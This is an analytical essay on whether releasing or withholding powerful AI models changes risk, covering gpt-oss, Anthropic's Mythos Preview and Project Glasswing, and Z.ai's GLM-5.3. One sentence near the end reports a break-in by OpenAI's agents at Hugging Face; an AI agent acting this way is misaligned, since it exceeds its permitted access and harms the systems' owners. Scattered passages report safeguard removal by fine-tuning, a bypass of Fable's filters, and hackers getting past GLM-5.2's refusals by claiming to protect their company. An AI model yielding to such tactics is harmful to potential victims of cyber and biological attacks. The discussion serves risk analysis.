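The study may even overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss special training but did not give it to the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of the rivals. An attacker with the skill and money to retrain gpt-oss could have retrained Kimi K2 instead. When Wallace and colleagues compared the published version of gpt-oss with its rivals, all without web search, at least one rival scored at or near its level on most tests.

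Other limitations could have led OpenAI to underestimate how much gpt-oss added to what existing models offered. The training sets were small and the tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Test scores also don't measure how cheap or convenient a model is to use. Williams and colleagues point out that bad actors may not know which existing model would help them most, may find it hard to switch to that model, and may do more harm with two models than with either alone. Because gpt-oss was popular, it probably reached some people who had never tried Kimi K2. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

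Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is less useful for the no-difference argument than comparing it with other open models. OpenAI can still correct or withdraw o3. In April 2025 it reversed an update to another closed model, GPT-4o, after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. This assumes that o3's safeguards provide no protection. AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare, and publishing an open model as capable as o3 takes that time away.

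Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured its model against a moving target, by its own internal standards and without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is a little harsh, since SecureBio helped with the testing and METR, an independent evaluator, gave feedback, but OpenAI still made the decision alone. The target did move, since Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them in its analysis. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

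On this evidence, holding gpt-oss back would have kept very little from attackers, because they already had models nearly as useful for biology and would have had others within weeks. OpenAI's case for release was stronger than that of the Brown students who copied GPT-2 in 2019, because it could point to models that people had already downloaded, while the students argued from what others could publish.

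### Ten releases, each slightly worse

Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level, even if none was a clear step up from the one before.

How much risk a release appears to add depends on the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI (for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed companies' safety frameworks and found that developers don't consistently specify which one they mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other comparisons in use, including human performance, a company's own previous model, and competitors' models, which some companies also use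 to decide how strong their own safeguards should be.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon and that 1% of them succeed without AI. Ten developers then publish models one after another. Under one rule, each release may raise the success rate by at most one percentage point above the rate with the best model already published. Under another, it may raise that rate by at most 30% of its current value. Every developer goes up to the limit.

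| Models published | Success rate, one-point rule | Success rate, 30% rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 6% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 11% | 13.8% |

Successful attacks rise from one a year to 11 under the first rule and to about 14 under the second. The 30% rule is stricter at first, but the increase it allows grows from 0.3 attacks a year for the first release to 3.2 for the tenth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

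With a pre-AI baseline and a limit of five points in total, the one-point series would have ended after the fifth model.

All ten developers have done the arithmetic correctly. Under the one-point rule, each release causes one extra successful attack a year, so ten releases cause ten. Unlike the later releases by the five developers with identical models, which added nothing, each of these makes a difference, and its developer can say only that the difference is small.

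Imprecise tests make it easy to say that there is no difference at all. Some margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several percentage points wide. If a test can't detect an increase of less than two points, all ten developers in the example can truthfully report no measurable increase over the previous model. Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every plate, made the same excuse.

There is still a good argument for the post-AI baseline. The tenth developer can't recall the first nine models, and if it withholds its own, the success rate will be 10% instead of 11%. It would be odd to blame it for the nine points the earlier models added. If its model does enough good to outweigh one extra attack a year, an act-consequentialist should want it published, even if the earlier releases were regrettable. The pre-AI baseline is useful for deciding when governments and companies need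 to bring the total risk down. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

But even a developer that cares only about its own effects should consider more than the post-AI comparison, because its release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Suppose the best published model gives a 2% success rate, and one company is holding back a model that would give 4% because the one-point rule forbids releasing it. A second company then publishes a model that gives 3%. Its marginal risk is one point, but the rule now allows the first company to publish too. If the first company does, the rate rises to 4%, and the second company's counterfactual difference is two points, twice its marginal risk.

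*marginal risk is bs*, a forum post, objects more bluntly that the concept is an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It imagines a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post is surely right that other laboratories' carelessness wouldn't make this acceptable, but marginal risk, correctly calculated, gives the same answer. If ten other laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 9.6%. An eleventh raises it to about 10.5%, so its marginal risk is nearly the full 1%. Substitutes reduce marginal risk when attackers need only one source, as with a model that helps them make a weapon, but do little to reduce it when each source can cause a separate accident.

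### A hundred thousand expected deaths a year

In May 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Soon afterward, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if models with that capability were free to download, they would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

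Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts COVID's death toll at about 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.3 points or some chance of deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. A few well-publicised early attacks could also inspire others, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

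The estimate compares a world with such open models to one in which nobody publishes any and closed models have good safeguards, so it is a total for all such models. A developer that publishes a second, equally capable model adds far fewer deaths than the estimate.

The developer that publishes first can't claim the same discount, and "someone else will release it soon" is a poor excuse when the expected death toll is so large. Suppose a rival is certain to publish an equal model six months later. If the deaths occur evenly over time, the first developer's release still causes half a year of them, or about 50,000 in expectation.

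It isn't certain that gpt-oss was below the threshold. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, with its abilities fully drawn out, was already past the limits in companies' safety policies, though OpenAI had judged that it wasn't. Since the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, the comparison with o3 is reassuring only to someone who accepts OpenAI's judgement of o3.

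A commenter on the essay compared the 100,000 deaths with a historical average. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year, which would be about 2.36 million people in 2025. Greenblatt's figure would add 4.2% to that. The commenter had little idea whether this was too low or too high. The comparison makes the estimate look less outlandish, though the average includes the 1918 influenza pandemic and may not be a good guide to the present. The deaths would still be serious, just as a 5% rise in heart attacks would be.

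Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this through ordinary economic benefits, open release would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as a closed service. Greenblatt doubts that it would.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Greenblatt worries most about much more powerful systems escaping human control, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from takeover and other causes linked to AI. Publishing the models might reduce this larger risk, because researchers outside the companies can study open-weight models in ways that closed services don't allow, and because powerful public models make more people aware of what is coming.

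The reduction could be small. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion, so if publishing for a year lowered that expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. But publishing could just as easily raise the toll by as much. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models may also help outsiders build more capable AI faster, which would probably be bad. Readers who think takeover is unlikely, or who expect governments and companies to handle it well, have much less reason to accept the deaths.

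Greenblatt also says that the benefit would be substantially lower if closed companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by opening its models to researchers, without making them available to bioterrorists. This makes the argument a better criticism of closed companies than a reason for any particular company to publish its models.

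Greenblatt won't campaign for publishing because it would bring definite risks for uncertain benefits, and considers it a unilateral and aggressive act by a company. But Greenblatt also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against it, partly because open models are popular and opposing them would use up a lot of political influence. Greenblatt isn't much persuaded by arguments for setting a precedent early, like the one Shlegeris gave Leahy, and would rather see companies held to their existing safety policies.

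The verdict changes with more capable models. Greenblatt expects open release to be harmful once they can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. It would probably also be harmful once they can significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons.

### Proposals for judging later releases

By 2026 researchers were trying to turn these one-off judgements into standard procedures. Zhang proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop developers from seeing the results first and then choosing the kind of attacker that makes those results look best.

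It would also have clarified the gpt-oss study, which assumed a skilled attacker with a large budget, although OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns novices. Wallace and colleagues treated the skilled attacker's abilities as an upper limit on a novice's. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points to another reason to test for skilled attackers. An expert team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download. This happened quickly with gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed appeared after its release.

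The framework by Tse and colleagues is the most detailed of the proposals. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the rules. It asks developers both to test the worst case, as OpenAI did, and to compare the model with existing tools and closed models. They then place it in one of three zones:

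- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as giving vetted researchers access first or releasing in stages, as Z.AI did with its GLM-5.3 model.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line set in advance for a particular danger, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

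Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor or block users. They also make the threshold depend on society's defences. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable later if DNA suppliers had since started screening orders properly.

Part of the framework again measures models against a moving baseline. Models more capable than the closed frontier get the most intensive testing, while those well below it need only lighter measures. Because the closed frontier keeps advancing, a model that needed intensive testing in January could need only a light check by December while remaining just as useful to a terrorist. The red lines guard against this if developers apply them to every model, including those far behind the frontier, and judge each model by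 what it can do, regardless of what its rivals can do.

Better technical safeguards would make these decisions easier. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data, for example, leaves less for an attacker to recover. Greenblatt guessed that filtering out virology data might cut the risk to a half or a third of its level. OpenAI had halved some of the biology data used for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering worked much better, and conclude that the method's details matter. They also list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models.

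Özcan and colleagues want shared standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models, because each developer currently judges its own release. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether successive releases have together added too much risk. That would catch the problem in the example of the ten models, if somebody acts on the result. A single developer that finds the total risk too high can only withhold its next model, and its rivals may release theirs anyway.

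## Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: what holding a model back achieved

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic had trained it for general use, but it turned out to be better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a few of the thousands of serious flaws the model had found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs use, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

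Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

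Anthropic also said that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers with no commitment to safety. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. So Anthropic withheld the model even though it accepted the premise of the no-difference argument, that others would soon supply the capability.

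Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model were all about consequences. It did not say that supplying such a model would be wrong regardless of what others did. It hoped to offer similar models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block misuse, which it believed no company yet had. The case for withholding therefore depends on how long the delay lasted and what people did with the time.

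### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold publicly.

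Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By the same date Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of 75 repairs, or 14%. The Next Web applied that rate to all 10,000 flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for repairs to its partners' own products, so the overall rate could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software. It covers flaws found by all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

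| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws they knew about, and one in 60 of those the models had flagged. The number reported had more than tripled since 22 May, when it was 1,596, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The models work quickly, but a person still has to check each finding, write a report and design a fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At about 90 repairs a month, roughly the average since April, maintainers would need about four years to clear the remaining reports. That estimate is probably too pessimistic,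 because some reports are false alarms and some repairs go unannounced, but a patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

Outside checks suggest that the headline numbers also overstate how serious the flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's records about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's summary also counted 421 repairs, but its itemised list showed 202. Garrity still thinks such tools are very useful for finding flaws.

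The fastest repairs were made with Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed to the companies fixing their own code instead of going through volunteers. Most Glasswing partners also own their code, so they may have been quick too. Still, the comparison suggests that the speed of repair depends more on who does it than on how advanced the model is.

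### Who got in, and who else held back

A small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web reported that they belonged to a private Discord channel where people collect information about unreleased AI models, and that they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. Fortune (2026) added that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had used the model ever since but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems.

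The intruders could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out once it knew how they had got in. It couldn't have done that with a downloaded copy. But the incident also shows why widening access is risky. If each organisation with access had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200.

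Anthropic still widened access. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In August it began putting a successor model inside security products, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Users of these products receive a suggested patch or an alert but can't instruct the model directly. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

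Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers of access that have existed since October. The lowest covers defensive tasks such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals, including volunteer maintainers, can apply for it by proving their identity and describing their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The second is for organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission. The third covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

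In the spring, OpenAI similarly gave a hacking-oriented model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security professionals, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. Withholding achieves more when rivals do it too, because attackers then have to wait for the first developer that doesn't. But OpenAI also sold GPT-5.5 to the public, which turned out to be a closer substitute for Mythos Preview than GPT-5.4-Cyber was.

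### How fast substitutes arrive

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The two types of test AISI used produced different results.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking encryption or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest call for an expert with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

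The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. When a model gets stuck, AISI can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model lost track of a long task. The ranges also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes one might fail against a well-guarded company. But the results could also understate what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and a determined attacker would.

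A bigger problem is that the estimate describes how quickly open models matched closed ones from before April. AISI warned that its figures couldn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two April models that had made such large jumps in its tests.

A joint British and American assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), soon gave a partial answer. It tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July and was about to publish as open weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 attempts to attack a browser component, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. So after three and a half months, open-weight models were still well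 behind Mythos Preview, though Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later caught up.

Closed substitutes arrived much sooner. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and by July four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones". Anthropic was never going to publish the weights of Mythos Preview, so the realistic alternative to withholding it was to sell it as a closed model. A criminal who hoped to trick such a model into helping could try GPT-5.5 within weeks, so the delay was short. It lasted months only for attackers who wanted a model that nobody could monitor, and a closed Mythos Preview wouldn't have given them one.

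Selling Mythos Preview might have helped rivals catch up. Developers can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the allegation. If it's right, rivals can copy a model more easily once it is on sale, so withholding it lengthens the time they need to catch up.

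### What a delay is worth

The value of withholding a model for a while is roughly:

**value of delay = *h* × *L* + *R* − *b* × *W***

Here *h* is the harm avoided in each month that attackers lack the capability, and *L* is the number of months before a substitute reaches them. *R* is the lasting value of the repairs that the chosen defenders make because of their head start. The people shut out lose benefits worth *b* a month, including repairs they could have made themselves, and *W* is the number of months the company withholds the model. We assume the company withholds the model at least until the substitute arrives.

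The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. In the first row, *h* is 30, *b* is 20 and repairs are worth 12 for each month of head start.

| Situation | Harm avoided | Repairs | Benefits lost | Value of delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Substitute after 5 months, then general release | 150 | 60 | 100 | 110 |
| Substitute after 2 months, then general release | 60 | 24 | 40 | 44 |
| As in the first row, but defenders finish few repairs | 150 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
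| As in the first row, but those shut out lose 45 a month | 150 | 60 | 225 | −15 |
| Substitute after 5 months, but the company waits 12 | 150 | 60 | 240 | −30 |
| Attackers already have an equal model, and the company waits 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The sooner others catch up, the less a delay is worth, but its value doesn't become negative, because the harm avoided, the repairs made and the drawbacks of waiting all shrink together. If someone else will have the same capability in two months, less is at stake, but that isn't a reason to release the model today.

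The delay does more harm than good if the people shut out lose enough, or if the company keeps withholding the model too long after attackers have a substitute. In the first row, the gains come to 210 and each month of waiting subtracts 20, so the value reaches zero after ten and a half months. The last row applies only if the people shut out can't use the attackers' model instead. If they can, they lose much less.

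The harm avoided is the hardest part to estimate. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, or about $42 billion a month, though it says the number is very uncertain. Nobody has measured how much attackers with a model like Mythos Preview could add to that cost, but if they could raise it by a tenth of one per cent, *h* would be about $42 million.

Some of that harm may also only be postponed. If all of it is, the value of withholding in the first row falls to 60 − 100 = −40, and only the repairs can justify the policy. The open-source figures are discouraging, since maintainers had fixed only 629 reported flaws in about the time an open-weight rival takes to arrive. Mozilla's 271 repairs are more encouraging. The biggest unknown is how much the other partners fixed in their own products.

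Anthropic's timing looks sensible by this calculation. It opened Mythos-class models to individual defenders after six months, within the lag that AISI had measured for open-weight models. But if GPT-5.5 counts as the substitute, Anthropic kept most defenders waiting for several months after attackers could try a similar model.

### The government's turn in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as the new Mythos 5, which was still limited to selected users, but its filters blocked most hacking work. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered every foreign national inside or outside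 the country, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's filters. It said that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, and that public models such as GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass.

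This was a no-difference argument, and Anthropic had rejected one in April. The two positions are compatible, because the substitutes it discussed in April didn't exist yet, while anybody could already use the one it discussed in June. But the June argument covered only the technique Anthropic had seen. The company also admitted that somebody would probably find a much broader way round the filters eventually, and GPT-5.5's ability to find a few minor flaws is weak evidence of how much damage that could do.

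Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Some sources date the release to 13 June and others to 16 June because Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its coding service on the 13th and published the weights on the 16th (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also gives the 16th for the open-weight release. The later date matters here because people couldn't download the model and run it without Z.ai seeing what they were doing until the weights were published.

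GLM-5.2 didn't replace what the order had removed, though the timing of its release made the suspension look futile. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described officials arguing over how to release Anthropic's models while Silicon Valley praised the Chinese one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and Anthropic sold more capable Opus models throughout the suspension. Z.ai also wasn't responding to the order, because it can't have trained such a large model in four days.

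GLM-5.2 offered attackers privacy and a low price. Axios reported that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, sometimes just by telling it they wanted to protect their company. The model takes up 1.51 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that it is harder to run than to download. But Willison counted nine companies that would run it for customers, mostly for less than a third of what GPT-5.5 cost. A security consultant told Axios that much of the AI-written attack code in circulation wasn't very good, and that few criminals yet had the skill to use these models on a large scale.

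The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls were gone. In return, Anthropic offered to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

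By the formula above, the suspension itself probably did more harm than good. It kept attackers from a model whose filters they would have had to get past before misusing it. It also took away defenders' best tool for finding flaws, for almost three weeks in some cases, which slowed the repairs that might have justified a delay. Officials may have known about something worse than the technique Anthropic saw, and outsiders can't rule that out without the evidence. The promise of earlier testing could also prove valuable, though the government might have obtained it without a shutdown.

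### Publicity and favouritism

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Anthropic held the model back for the reasons it gave. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls the April announcement self-serving and points out that few people could check it. He cites a British group that found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful, and a company in Prague that reproduced some of the results with a smaller, cheaper model and better supporting software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he adds that almost none of the flaws had been patched yet and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing the details.

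Anthropic gained from the project. The announcement brought it a great deal of attention, and partners pay five times the price of its Opus models once they have used up their free credits. But a company can profit from a decision that also prevents harm, so its motives don't settle whether the delay was worthwhile. AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs show that the capability was real. Reproducing a finding that somebody has announced is also usually easier than making it first. Describing a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later compare with the full details.

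Schneier makes a stronger case about how unusual the model was. If GPT-5.5 was about as capable, the public had access to a similar model almost at once, and Anthropic's restriction prevented less than the announcement implied.

Other critics objected to the choice of partners. Tech Brew (2026) reported in a headline that a random Discord group had got Mythos before CISA, the American cyber defence agency. The first partners were mostly large technology companies that already had good security teams. A hospital with one overworked technician had no chance of getting access, even though it might be an easier target for attackers.

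Anthropic can reply that repairing widely used software protects people who never touch the model. Once the hospital installs Mozilla's fixes to Firefox, its browser is safer. But those fixes don't help with the hospital's custom software or with systems it has set up badly. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time. Later that year, Hugging Face had to fall back on open models to defend itself, which is the kind of problem these critics had in mind.

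### Saxe's case for wide access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Joshua Saxe argues that withholding models makes people less safe. He points out that defenders can use the same models as attackers. Defenders are also far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. They have more to gain from better models, too. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so a better model adds little to the team's abilities, whereas defenders are losing and have good reason to adopt new tools quickly.

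Saxe doubts that restricting closed models takes much away from attackers. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can remove their safeguards and train them further for hacking. Few serious attackers will rely on a closed model when its developer may be watching and can cut them off. He therefore wants developers to offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He also notes that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years without transforming crime, and that by July 2026 the crisis many had predicted hadn't come.

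Saxe thinks that, in the formula, *h* is small and *b* is large. If withholding prevents only 5 in harm a month and those shut out lose 45 a month, a five-month delay with the same repairs as before is worth 25 + 60 − 225 = −140.

His point about skilled attackers is a good one, but not all attackers are skilled. Shevlane and Dafoe's work on publication suggests that a release matters most to people who can use a capability but couldn't have produced it. A criminal who can't find new flaws in a browser gains much more from Mythos Preview than a state agency that finds them every month. The absence of a crisis is also weak evidence about the effects of wide release, since Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting some of their most capable hacking models at the time. It is better evidence about GPT-5.5, which was on public sale.

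Saxe's claim about defenders is harder to judge. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while defenders have to find it, fix it and get everyone to install the fix. The backlog in open-source software suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slow part, so giving the model to more people might mostly add to the backlog. But companies patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a model on general sale, which is what Saxe would expect. Wide access probably helps organisations that maintain their own code more than it helps the volunteers who are already behind.

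By October Anthropic had moved a long way towards what Saxe recommends for closed models. It was selling a filtered version to the general public and giving fuller access to people who could show that they did security work. The main remaining dispute is whether the six months of tighter restrictions before that were justified. I think a delay of some weeks was easy to justify in April, when nobody outside Anthropic had tested the safeguards and the partners had obvious repairs to make. The case for keeping small defenders out until October is much weaker, because GPT-5.5 was already available to attackers.

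Saxe goes further and wants American companies to publish the weights of stronger models too. He accepts that this would give attackers more capability that nobody can monitor, but he worries more that most businesses would otherwise run Chinese open-weight models, giving the Chinese government indirect control over software that executes commands on their servers. That is a reason to publish a good general model, but not necessarily the one best at breaking into computers. A company could first try to remove the most dangerous hacking skills, but the removal would have to survive fine-tuning, and it would probably also make the model worse at repairing software.

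## Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 2026: publishing what others had restricted

On 14 August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a general coding model that came close to it at hacking. Anthropic had limited its model to chosen partners. Z.ai said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights after about two weeks of security tests and work on safeguards. In the meantime, selected partners could try the model. Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, thought the company's wording echoed Project Glasswing. Z.ai also said it would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users.

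Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing model weights for safety reasons before. Concordia and Z.ai wrote a release framework together in 2026, so Wagner isn't a neutral judge. The wait was also shorter than promised. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, eleven days after the announcement.

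Z.ai published two models under different licences, which may be why descriptions of the terms conflict. The smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the standard MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files. The full model's licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition. A company that sells access to models, and whose corporate group takes in more than $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This condition affects a handful of large cloud companies. It does not cover criminal gangs, which would ignore a licence anyway. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times and Flash about 441,000 times.

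### The argument for an open shield

Z.ai publicly defended the release by arguing that it would do good, rather than that it would make no difference. The company wrote on X that an open world needs an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It argued that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control those tools. It offered to audit selected open-source projects and to let maintainers run a GLM model over their code. By its own count, its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in widely used software such as the Linux kernel.

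Many of these defenders had few other options. Mythos-class models were reaching only a small share of the organisations that Anthropic itself thought would need them, and June's export order had shown that even those with access could lose it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if measures against AI risk can also serve as political leverage, restrictions on access deserve scrutiny. A hospital in Jakarta or Lyon can lose an American service it depends on because of a dispute it has no part in, but it can keep running a model it has downloaded.

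The open letter that Microsoft published in July had made the same case against leaving defenders dependent on a few closed providers. Hugging Face had this problem that month when guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests as it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Axios reported, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

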